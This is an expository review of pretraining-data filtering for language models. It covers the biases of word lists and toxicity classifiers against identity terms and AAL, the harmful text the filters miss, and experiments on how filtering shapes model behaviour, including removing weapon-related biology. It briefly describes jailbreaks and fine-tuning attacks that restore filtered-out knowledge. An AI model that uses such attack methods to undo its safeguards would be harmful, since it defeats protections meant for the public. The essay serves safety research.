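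The students' written reasons show how much the decision to remove a sentence depends on the reader's values. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as goods, and 22 for keeping because the sentences made sex workers visible. One of the 22 was an advert for call girls in Hyderabad, which a student wanted to keep because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Many developers would readily remove the advert, and so would many people who object to filters that remove text about women.

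### When removal is not a mistake

The advert points to a general problem with these audits. They mostly count how often filters remove text about a group, but removing text is an error only if the text was harmless.

In a hypothetical example, two identity words each appear on 1,000 pages. Pornography makes up 400 of the first word's pages and 20 of the second's. A filter removes 90% of pornographic pages and 5% of the rest, whichever word they contain.

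| | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Pornographic pages removed | 360 of 400 | 18 of 20 |
| Harmless pages removed | 30 of 600 | 49 of 980 |
| Overall removal rate | 39% | 6.7% |
| Harmless share of pages before filtering | 60% | 98% |
| Harmless share of pages after filtering | 93% | 99.8% |

The filter removes pages with the first word almost six times as often as pages with the second, but its false positive rate is 5% for both. In the filtered corpus, the first word appears mostly on ordinary pages. That isn't obviously worse for the group than a larger corpus in which two in five pages with the word are pornography.

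The real figures for "lesbian" in C4 may resemble the first column, because 78% of the removed pages in the sample were sexual or offensive. The prominence of pornographic actors among the women whom the filters removed fits the same pattern. This weakens the claim that word lists discriminate against these groups, though the lists still remove some pages about same-sex marriage.

Toxicity classifiers have the best-documented bias against identity words. Jigsaw's template sentences were identical except for the identity word, so any difference in their scores came from that word. But these classifiers removed the least text, less than 1% of any group's mentions in Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment. C4's list removed more, though much of that removal was easier to justify.

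Separating bias from base rates would require taking a random sample of pages that mention each group, having people identify the harmless ones, and counting how many of those a filter removes. The result would depend on who judged the pages. Reclaimed slurs are especially hard to judge, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that attitudes to them differ even within a community. Removing the sentence about fear for gay relatives would have counted as correct under the judgments of the control raters in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, but as a mistake under those of the LGBTQ raters.

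## What unwanted material passes the filters?

Filters that remove harmless pages also let unwanted text through, for three main reasons. The text may contain a kind of harm the filter wasn't built to detect, such as a private phone number in a corpus filtered only for obscenity. It may express a targeted kind of harm without the usual words, like a polite essay arguing that some ethnic group is inferior. Or it may be well written, and a quality classifier can score well-written text highly whatever it argues. A more accurate toxicity classifier might catch the essay, but it would still miss the phone number.

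### Harm that the filters don't look for

Stranisci and colleagues also gave their audit's three guardrails 257,210 sentences that none of their four filters had flagged. The filters were C4's word list, Hatebase, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language. Each guardrail rated between 3,921 and 10,800 of the sentences unsafe (1.5 to 4.2%).

| Guardrail | Most common categories among its "unsafe" verdicts |
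|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | Intellectual property 34.7%, privacy 33.9%, indiscriminate weapons 6.7% |
| MD-Judge (released with a safety test called SALAD-Bench) | Representation and toxicity 75.1%, socioeconomic harms 11.8%, information and safety 9.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Non-violent illegal acts 24.0%, politically sensitive topics 22.8%, sexual content 19.7% |

None of the four filters covers intellectual property or privacy, which accounted for over two-thirds of Llama Guard's verdicts. The filters also do not cover most illegal activity. For example, all four passed an advert for cannabis sweets, which two of the guardrails rated unsafe and the third rated "controversial".

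These are gaps in what developers chose to filter, rather than mistakes by the filters. Some developers handle part of the problem separately, as Reflection did when it scrubbed sensitive personal data from Beam's corpus. Personal data matters because a model can repeat it. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites earlier research that recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2 by querying it.

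The copyright figure is harder to interpret because a guardrail can't determine from one sentence who owns the text or whether the owner has agreed to its use. Llama Guard presumably flagged sentences about copying, such as offers of pirated software. It would not flag an ordinary news article used without permission, so the figure is a poor measure of how much copyrighted text is in a corpus.

A classifier's training strongly affects which harms it catches. Mendu and colleagues tested HateBERT, which was trained on Reddit posts, on web pages covering hate, misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. It caught only 29% of the pages labelled toxic. After they trained it further on pages labelled with these categories, it caught 78%. Some of the gain probably came from training on web pages, but much of it must have come from learning to recognise more kinds of harm.

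### Hateful text without the usual words

MD-Judge placed 2,948 of the unflagged sentences, or 1.1% of the set, in its largest category, "representation and toxicity". This category covers hateful and demeaning text, which Hatebase, HateBERT and Dolma's classifier are all meant to catch.

It's unclear how many of these the filters should have removed. The guardrails also rejected adverts for escorts and webcam models that had passed every filter, and a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of letting in foreigners to win votes. Some readers would call that sentence demeaning to immigrants. One of the two students who checked the systems' decisions worried that removing it would lose a political point of view.

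The guardrails are classifiers too, and they often disagree. Across all sentences, flagged and unflagged, Cohen's kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 and 0.30 between Llama Guard and the other two. Each guardrail agreed more with C4's word list than with any of the other filters, perhaps because sexual vocabulary influences all of them. This makes the guardrails a questionable measure of hate speech in particular.

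The students would have removed only 8.7% of the guardrail-flagged sentences they read. At that rate, they would have removed about 256 of the 2,948 flagged sentences, or about one in 1,000 of all the sentences that passed the filters. This is a rough estimate because their sample wasn't random.

The unflagged sentences also came from documents that contained flagged ones, so they are probably worse than typical web text. C4's builders would have removed many of them because they discarded whole pages. The count shows that sentence-level filters can miss the kind of text they target, but not how common such text is in a finished corpus.

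Other tests also suggest that hateful text is harder to catch than sexual text. Mendu and colleagues trained a classifier, HarmFormer, on 253,000 web pages. The table compares HarmFormer's recall for three types of harm with that of the GPT-4o prompt that labeled its training data.

| Type of harm | GPT-4o prompt, checked against experts | HarmFormer, checked against the GPT-4o prompt |
|---|---|---|
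| Sexual | 87% | 88% |
| Hate and violence | 61% | 44% |
| Ideological (misinformation, radicalisation and so on) | 57% | 57% |

Pornography has a fairly distinctive vocabulary, but hate speech shares much of its vocabulary with news reports about it, so a classifier has to distinguish them by the writer's intent. Even GPT-4o, which is far too expensive to run on a whole crawl, missed about four in ten of the pages that experts had identified as hateful or violent.

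Commercial moderation services also have trouble detecting implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without openly abusing it. *Lost in Moderation* found that Perspective and Microsoft's service were the worst at this of those it audited. About 20% of the hateful texts that the services missed were implicit. The services rely on identity words, which leads them to flag harmless text about minorities and makes them less accurate on hateful text without those words.

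### Does a quality filter remove harmful text?

If hateful or obscene text is usually badly written, a quality filter might remove most of what a harm filter misses. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested this by checking how many of the sentences flagged by their word lists and toxicity classifiers would be kept by their two quality classifiers.

The classifier that used Wikipedia as its reference set kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones. (The second figure is from the paper's table; its text gives 93.5%.) The classifier based on OpenWebText, the collection of pages linked from Reddit, kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both therefore removed flagged text less often than other text.

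This makes flagged text more common in the filtered corpus:

share after filtering = share before filtering × (share of flagged text kept / share of all text kept)

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 sentences are flagged before quality filtering.

| | Before filtering | Wikipedia classifier | OpenWebText classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 100,000 | 85,000 | 55,000 |
| Flagged sentences | 1,000 | 905 | 693 |
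| Flagged share | 1.00% | 1.06% | 1.26% |

Filtering reduces the number of flagged sentences but raises their share by about 6% with the Wikipedia classifier and 26% with the OpenWebText classifier. The share matters more to a developer who will train on the same number of tokens with or without filtering.

These figures count flagged text, which isn't always harmful. Some of the flags came from the word list, which also flags the name Dick. Stranisci and Hardmeier's quality classifiers were also crude. They sorted every word into one of 1,000 slots, so they couldn't distinguish the many unrelated words that shared a slot. A modern quality classifier might do better.

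An older study, *What's in the Box?*, helps to explain the result. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) examined 5.8 million pages from a late-2020 Common Crawl snapshot. They scored each page by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, using a model trained on high-quality text such as Wikipedia. They divided the pages by score into three equal groups and compared how many in each contained sexual or hateful terms.

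| Pages containing | All pages | Best-scoring third | Worst-scoring third |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 sexual term | 2.36% | 1.81% | 3.97% |
| At least 10 sexual terms | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% |
| At least 1 hateful term | 17.78% | 18.95% | 17.19% |
| At least 10 hateful terms | 1.16% | 1.17% | 1.70% |

Pages full of sexual terms were 89% rarer in the best-scoring third than in the whole sample, but pages with at least one such term were only 23% rarer. A quality filter can therefore remove a lot of pornography and still keep most sentences that a word list would flag. Hateful terms were about as common in the best-scoring third as in the whole sample. Some of those pages were presumably histories or news reports, but there was no sign that perplexity could separate them from hate speech.

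The GPT-3-style quality filter is no better at removing falsehoods, as it gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores. Altemir Marinas and colleagues built a search engine for training corpora and used it to search part of the looser version of FineWeb-Edu for "vaccines cause autism". Of the nine results they print, two appear to promote the claim, including one headed "Japanese Data Show Vaccines Cause Autism". Most of the others reject it or report on court cases about it.

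The search engine ranks pages by how well they match the query, so two in nine isn't an estimate of how much vaccine misinformation the corpus contains. But the results show that a list of false claims would make a poor filter, because the pages that debunk a claim have to repeat it.

### How often do toxicity classifiers agree?

Toxicity classifiers often flag different text, which gives developers less reason to be confident that little toxic text is getting through. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier had, or about 950, so the two agreed on only a quarter of the roughly 3,860 sentences that at least one of them flagged.

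The two classifiers disagree partly because they have different targets. The researchers used the version of Dolma's classifier that detects hate speech, while profanity-check detects offensive language more generally. A developer who relied on Dolma's classifier would keep about 1,200 sentences that profanity-check would remove. Someone would have to read those sentences to determine how many Dolma's classifier missed and how many profanity-check flagged wrongly.

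The classifiers agreed much more often on the 459 sentences that Perspective flagged. Profanity-check flagged 90% of them and Dolma's classifier flagged 77%. The researchers counted a sentence as flagged by Perspective only if it scored at least 0.8, so these were probably the most obvious cases.

Methods that flag similar shares of pages can also flag different pages. Luccioni and Viviano tried three ways of detecting hate speech, which flagged 4.0%, 5.2% and 6.4% of pages. One was a word list, which mostly found slurs. One classifier also found debates about racial supremacy. Many of the sites that the other classifier flagged were pornographic and described violence against particular ethnic groups. Each method found clear examples of hate speech that the others had missed.

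Newer classifiers still often disagree. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) ran answers from five language models through four classifiers used in safety tests. For most pairs of classifiers, agreement (kappa) was below 0.20. This is weaker evidence about filters, because the texts were model outputs rather than web pages and the classifiers measured different things. One judged whether the model had refused a request, for example, while Perspective scored the toxicity of the wording.

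### How much harmful text is left in filtered corpora?

Mendu and colleagues used their GPT-4o prompt to label a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The prompt distinguishes "toxic" pages, which promote or cause harm, from "topical" ones, which discuss a harmful subject for purposes such as news or education. For example, a page encouraging extreme dieting would be toxic, while a guide to recovering from an eating disorder would be topical.

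| Share of pages labelled toxic | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| **Any of these** | **4.1%** | **2.1%** | **3.9%** |

Toxic pages make up almost as large a share of FineWeb as of the raw crawl. The share of sexual pages is less than half as large, but the share in every other category is slightly or substantially larger. Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower rates in C4 and FineWeb to keyword filters. That makes sense for C4, but FineWeb doesn't use a word list, so its list of blocked adult sites is a more likely reason for the drop in sexual pages.

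The other categories probably make up a larger share of the filtered corpora because filters remove many shopping pages and other low-quality text. The same applies to valuable text such as topical pages, which make up 3.4% of Common Crawl, 6.8% of C4 and 10.6% of FineWeb.

With a million pages per corpus, sampling error is negligible, but labelling errors aren't. On the expert-labelled test set, the prompt had 87% precision and 79% recall. As with Perspective, precision is lower on the web because toxic pages are rarer there. Even a false positive rate of 1% would mean that about a quarter of the pages it flagged in Common Crawl weren't toxic. Missed pages would instead lower the estimate, particularly for hate and misinformation.

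Definitions matter even more. Luccioni and Viviano's lowest estimate of hate speech in Common Crawl, 4.0%, is about 20 times Mendu and colleagues' figure for toxic hate and violence. If Mendu and colleagues' figure also held for the older snapshot, at most one in 20 of the pages flagged in 2021 would have met their narrower definition. The older study is more useful as an early warning that filtering by quality leaves hateful language in place than as a measurement of how much there is.

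*Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes that developers publish such figures themselves, in a "data safety report card" for each corpus, because toxic text remains in most corpora after filtering by web address and word list. The card would give safety scores for a sample of the corpus and the number of harmful phrases per million tokens. Developers could count phrases across a whole corpus with little computation, but the counts, like word lists, would also include harmless text. When Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched for "transtrenders", a derogatory term for some transgender people, the top five results included an essay asking people to stop using the word and a page from an investment firm called Transtrend.

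### Why a small share is still a lot of text

If the 0.3% of FineWeb's pages that are hateful and violent are of average length, they contain 45 billion of its 15 trillion tokens, the equivalent of 450,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. A further filter that caught 90% of this text would still leave the equivalent of 45,000 books.

Stricter selection leaves less hateful or violent text in total, even if the share stays the same. At the same 0.3%, FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens would include about 4 billion tokens of it. This text is mixed in with several hundred times as much other text, so the amount alone doesn't show how much a model learns from it. Luccioni and Viviano worried that even a small proportion could lead a model to produce similar text, but they didn't test this. Some research has found that a small number of documents can affect a model's behaviour.

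Developers can catch some of the consequences of material their filters missed by checking a model's output before users see it. Altemir Marinas and colleagues point out that this works only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without those checks, so its developers have more reason to care about what their filters missed.

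## Do filtering errors change what the trained model does?

To learn whether filtering errors change a model's behavior, researchers have to train at least two models on text that differs only in the filtering, because counting the pages wrongly removed or kept doesn't measure behavior. This is expensive, so most of these experiments use small models. So far, filters aimed at a particular subject, such as the biology behind biological weapons, have changed models a great deal and mostly as intended. Filters for toxicity and quality have had more mixed effects, some of them unwanted.

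### Filtering out toxic text

DeepMind's *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and three more on versions of C4 that left out documents scoring above a threshold on Perspective. Each model then generated 25 continuations for each of 100,000 passage openings from the web. The last two columns show how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

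| Highest Perspective score allowed in training | Share of C4 documents left | Toxic openings | Harmless openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

People who rated samples of the output agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But the filters also removed a lot of harmless text. A Perspective score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, and only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or higher. The mildest filter removed 15% of documents, or about 25 for each one that scored that high. The strictest removed about 130 for each one.

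Screening the output worked better than any of these filters. The team left the training data unchanged, generated up to four continuations, and used the first one that a separate classifier passed, or the least toxic if none passed. That cut the two rates to 31% and 5%.

Reducing toxicity also made the models worse at text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. The DeepMind team blames over-filtering of text about these groups, which it says makes a model less able to write about them, even positively.

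Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found a similar side effect in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, though none of their four methods filtered a pretraining corpus. They started with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that was already pretrained. One method trained it further on comments that people had labelled non-toxic. The other three changed how the model generated text, for example by producing ten continuations and keeping the least toxic.

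"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" tested detoxification methods on harmless tweets in African American Language (AAL), the same tweets rewritten in white-aligned English, and tweets that mentioned minority identities. A method called PPLM, which pushes the model's internal state away from whatever a classifier considers toxic, multiplied perplexity (how poorly the model predicts a text) by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity words. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAL as on white-aligned English. With GeDi, which steers generation using a second model trained on non-toxic text, it was almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. The models' continuations of AAL tweets also tended to go off topic.

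Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled comments, which came from Jigsaw and have the usual biases against AAL and identity words. A developer who filters a corpus with a classifier trained on the same comments would pass on the same mistakes. The effect of filtering might be much smaller, though, because steering pushes a model away from AAL at every word it generates, whereas a filter only removes examples from its training data.

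### What else changes when toxic text goes

A model that has seen little abuse may also be bad at recognising it, which matters if it is used for moderation. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one feature of the training data at a time. Filtering by Perspective score reduced toxic output, but it also reduced the models' ability to identify toxic text, even after further training on that task. The models that identified it best were trained with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

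They also tested the models on about 30 sets of questions from various subjects. The table compares some of their filters with no filter.

| Text removed from C4 | Share of C4 left | Average change in question-answering performance |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic text | 92% | +1.7% |
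| Lowest-quality text, mild filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest-quality text, strict filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest-quality text | 73% | −3.1% |

(A threshold of 0.5 removes far more here than in the DeepMind experiment, partly because Longpre and colleagues started from a version of C4 that still had the pages its word list removes. Those pages are unusually long.)

The smaller differences could be noise. Having less text to train on can't fully explain why toxicity filters hurt, because the strict quality filter discarded more than half the corpus and still improved the average. Toxicity filters may hurt because they remove some of the more useful text. Documents with high toxicity scores also had higher quality scores than the rest. In the Pile, which the team also studied, books were the most profane source and among the best written.

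This could also explain why quality filtering increased toxic output. If well-written text contains more swearing and sex, a filter that selects good writing will keep more of those too. But removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic output, which this explanation doesn't predict. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score can't account for their results.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further and argue for keeping toxic text on purpose. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on varying mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic training text made a model's output more toxic before any correction, but it also made toxicity less entangled with other features in the model's internal representations. This helps inference-time intervention, which shifts those representations in a chosen direction while the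 model is writing. After this intervention, models trained on toxic text had a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability than models trained without it.

This approach seems reasonable for a company that runs its own model. It's riskier for an open-weight model, whose users can leave out the correction. The experiment also tested only small models.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports a newer comparison of models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained on the whole corpus. A second, "Filtered" model processed the same text, but the researchers excluded every document with a safety score of 3 or more from the training objective, so the model was not trained to predict those documents. They contained 5.5% of the tokens, and the audit of the classifier suggests that most of the documents were at worst mildly harmful.

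The filter doesn't seem to have changed the model's values. In a set of moral dilemmas about AI systems, the filtered and unfiltered models both made choices that put learning and creativity ahead of the other 14 values. The researchers also trained models with short first-person comments added to about a tenth of the documents, in which an imagined assistant judged the text by a written set of principles. Models that had these comments throughout pretraining put truthfulness and justice first. They also resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, better than either the filtered or the unfiltered model.

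The comments added only 0.55% to the amount of text, yet they had more effect than removing ten times as much. The comparison favours the comments somewhat, because all the models then trained on conversations written in the same imagined assistant's voice as the comments. Still, a developer probably can't give a model particular values just by deleting documents that conflict with them.

### Unsafe output from safe training data

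Even a filter that missed nothing might leave much unwanted behaviour. The clearest evidence comes from image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model several times on about 8 million images, varying the share that a classifier had labelled unsafe. They then tested each version with 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to elicit unsafe images.

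With the original 1.2% of unsafe images in the training data, 20.6% of the model's output was unsafe. With no unsafe images, 16.6% still was. The researchers then removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, which was 14.7% of the pool, and the unsafe share of the output fell to 13.6%. Unsafe images that the filters missed can't explain much of this, because only 1.0% of the remaining images were flagged by a majority of the classifiers that had played no part in the filtering.

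Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the model combines harmless things it has learned into harmful pictures. For example, a model that can draw a knife, a person and a red stain can presumably draw a stabbing. On ordinary prompts, however, only about 1% of images were unsafe, whatever the training data.

Their experiment also suggests that the share of harmful material matters more than the total amount. When 96,000 unsafe images were mixed into 8 million images, 20.6% of the model's output was unsafe. When the same 96,000 were mixed into 1 million, the figure was 26.2%. Doubling the length of training at a fixed share made almost no difference. If language models behave the same way, a quality filter that raises the share of hateful pages in a corpus could make the model worse even though it reduces their number.

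Insults are probably like stabbings in this respect, since a model can compose an insult from words that appeared in harmless training text. Answering a technical question about a virus is much harder if the training text contained nothing on the subject.

### Removing a subject

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a filter could keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter used only the word list, and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

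The researchers measured the lost knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that never shows the model the options together and instead checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

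The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version. They kept some ability on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, but did worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers found no overall loss in subjects other than biology.

The knowledge was also hard to restore. The team fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, which took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two high-end chips. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a few hundred steps are enough to undo most safeguards that developers add after pretraining, but filtering remained effective for all 10,000. One rival method, circuit breaking, disrupts a trained model's internal processing of dangerous text. It failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the same training did not restore the filtered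 models' knowledge. Presumably circuit breaking had blocked access to the knowledge without removing it.

Filtering can't stop a model from using facts that someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when it could read the abstracts. An assistant that can search the web could find such abstracts itself. Circuit breaking helped when the model was given the abstract, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who also fine-tuned the model.

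The team also tried to mislead models, not just keep them ignorant, by training them on biology papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to be wrong. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Removing single words

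A filter that removes whole documents also removes a lot of harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests removing only the unwanted tokens. The two researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because small models can learn enough of it to measure, and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu.

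They tried two ways of removing a token. In the first, a medical word stays in the text as context, but the model isn't trained to predict it. The second also replaces the word with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. Both depend on a small classifier that judges each token in context, because "virus" can be medical in one sentence and about computers in the next.

When both methods reduced medical ability equally, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did. Token filtering could also remove much more medical ability. An unfiltered model would need only about 1/30 as much computation to predict medical papers as well as the largest document-filtered model, and less than 1/7,000 as much to match the largest model trained with blanked-out tokens. The second figure is rough because the computation used for the researchers' models varied only by a factor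 of about 100, so they must have extended the trend well below their smallest unfiltered model.

With either kind of filtering, the largest models scored close to chance on medical exams. The token-filtered model answered everyday health questions correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. It sometimes produced fluent nonsense, such as the claim that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may not indicate that in its answers, which would be a problem for subjects people ask about.

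Developers can still train a filtered model to refuse health questions. After some of this training, the model trained with blanked-out tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many other requests. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

This looks like the opposite of the result for toxicity, where filtered models were worse at recognising the kind of text that had been removed from their training data. The researchers suggest that a filtered model can identify medical text simply because the words are unfamiliar, but can't identify abuse that way because most of the words also appear in its training data in other contexts. Consistent with this, their filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

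### How much do the classifier's mistakes matter?

The same researchers took their best token classifier, which was wrong about 11% of the time, and reversed some of its decisions at random to see how wrong labels affect the result. Reversing one in ten decisions raises the error rate to about 19%. The first few extra errors weakened the filter a lot, and further errors had less and less effect.

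A developer with a poor classifier can partly compensate by lowering the threshold, so that the filter removes nearly all of the target text along with a good deal of harmless text. Large models can then learn the harmless subjects from what remains, though they perform somewhat worse on everything. This works only if enough harmless text survives, which may be the case for biology in general but is unlikely for a small language variety that the filter keeps mistaking for its target. Random errors also do less harm than real classifier errors, which tend to fall repeatedly on the same kinds of text.

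In these experiments, filtering was more effective for larger models, but the researchers warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

Glarou and Jaggi point out that classifier errors can do more damage when developers also use the removed text in training. Their method, DETER, filters out the most medical 20% of a corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on the most medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. If the classifier misses a medical document, the model learns from it as usual. If it mistakes a biology document for a medical one, the model loses that document, and the reversed steps may also suppress its knowledge of biology. Glarou and Jaggi didn't vary the classifier's quality, so the size of this effect is unknown.

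Their results show how far the damage from filtering spreads. The table gives the increase in loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with an unfiltered model. A higher number means the model assigns the right answer a lower probability. The last column shows how much medical text an attacker would need to make a filtered model predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one. All the models have about 1 billion parameters.

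| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| DETER | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Both kinds of filtering damaged the model's knowledge of biology about a third as much as its knowledge of medicine. This is consistent with the finding that token filtering is more selective, because a document filter would have to remove far more text to do the same damage to medicine. Even a perfect medical filter would remove some biology, because some pages cover both subjects. A page about diabetes, for example, is medical by any definition, but it also explains what insulin does.

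The last column seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. Here, 0.10 million tokens, about one book's worth, undid document filtering. The results probably differ mainly because the two studies measured different things. A model can quickly learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which makes them easier to predict, without learning many of the facts needed to answer test questions. The models in Glarou and Jaggi's study were also much smaller. Claims that filtering is hard to undo should therefore specify what the attacker is trying to recover.

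### Does precision give developers more control?

The word list in *Deep Ignorance* worked despite its low precision because it caught almost everything it was meant to. A filter's recall largely determines whether the model loses the targeted knowledge, and its precision affects how much else the model loses.

Precision still matters for control, because as filters improve, developers will be able to remove a subject from a model's knowledge with fewer accidental losses. A developer who can only remove medicine by giving up a lot of biology may decide against it. With a more precise filter, the same developer could remove medicine, then another subject, and hardly see a change in general benchmark scores. Users would also be less likely to notice, unless they asked about a missing subject.

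*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a complete one. Restoring the filtered-out subject would take the company fairly few resources, though an attacker would still need a lot.

The experiments with narrow filters removed only two subjects, both of which have a distinctive technical vocabulary and tests for whether a model knows the facts. The results don't show that a filter could remove a political outlook or a sense of humour, which a model might piece together from many sources, as it apparently does with toxicity. A more precise toxicity filter would be worth building because it would spare more harmless text, but it wouldn't necessarily make the model less toxic.

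### Labelling text instead of removing it

Developers can also keep doubtful text and label it. In the simplest version, they put a marker in front of every document that a classifier flags as toxic. The model learns what kind of text follows the marker, and developers leave the marker out when the model is in use. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* mentions earlier work that used such markers for toxicity or trained models on text together with human feedback about it.

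Labelling pages instead of removing them should reduce the harm from most false positives, because the model can still learn facts and vocabulary from a mislabelled page. The model also learns what toxic text looks like, which toxicity filters seem to prevent.

But labels can pass on a classifier's biases too. If the classifier marks a lot of ordinary AAL as toxic, the model will learn to associate AAL with the marker and may produce less of it when the marker is absent. Something similar happened to the models that Xu and colleagues steered away from toxicity. The model would interpret AAL better than if it had never seen any, but might be just as unlikely to write it. With an open-weight model, anyone could also get toxic text by adding the marker.

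The comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* are a more elaborate kind of label. A language model read part of each document before commenting on it, so it could detect when the safety classifier had flagged something harmless. The model also commented on an equal amount of text that the classifier had classified as safe, so that the presence of a comment wouldn't itself indicate harm. Writing comments on 51 million documents takes much more computation than adding markers.

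### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of a filter's mistakes. Each filter removed both the text it targeted and text it caught by accident, and the researchers compared the resulting model with one trained with both included. To measure the harm from the mistakes alone, someone would have to put back only the text the filter should have kept.

Some existing comparisons come fairly close. Longpre and colleagues trained models on C4 with and without the pages its word list removes, but they tested the models on toxicity and general questions, not on dialect. The model trained on FineWeb predicted tweets in AAL better than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, but those two corpora differ in far more than their share of AAL.

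In the experiments on narrow filters, a few extra errors weakened the medical filter considerably, which suggests that a model can learn a lot from a modest amount of leftover text. C4's word list removed about two-fifths of the pages flagged as AAL, so enough may have remained that the effect on a model's grasp of AAL was small. FineWeb-Edu's classifier left only about one-thirtieth of the AAL text that would have remained if it had treated AAL like other text. That is closer to what the medical filters did to medical text, and a model trained only on FineWeb-Edu might be about as bad at AAL as the models trained on medically filtered text were at answering health questions.

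A direct test wouldn't need much text. Going by the published counts, C4's word list removed roughly 170,000 pages that a detector had flagged as AAL, out of nearly 400 million pages in total. Many of the flagged pages aren't in AAL, so AAL speakers would need to choose which ones to restore. Researchers could then train one model with the restored pages and another with the same amount of other text in their place, and ask AAL speakers to judge how well each model understands them.

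## How do human canons select, and how far do they control what people read?

People who select texts for others can recommend, require or forbid them. Schools, churches and publishers recommend works by keeping them in a canon, which in practice means teaching and reprinting them for generations. A syllabus is a much shorter list of texts that one class has to read. Censors use authority to stop people from printing, selling or reading something. Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* distinguishes censors who examine a work before publication from those who prohibit it afterwards.

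The effect of exclusion depends on whether a book is left off a syllabus, left out of the canon, or banned. Jane Austen's *Persuasion* stays in the canon even if a university doesn't teach it one year. *Adeline Mowbray*, by her contemporary Amelia Opie, is in hardly anyone's canon, but readers can still find a copy. An Italian who kept a forbidden book in 1600 risked excommunication and the loss of his property.

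### Who makes a literary canon?

Church authorities fixed the canon of scripture. Nobody has done this for literature, so critics disagree about who selects the literary canon. Von Hallberg (1984) wrote that people commonly see a canon as something that "other people, once powerful, have made". On that view, the remedy for an unfair canon is to choose different works.

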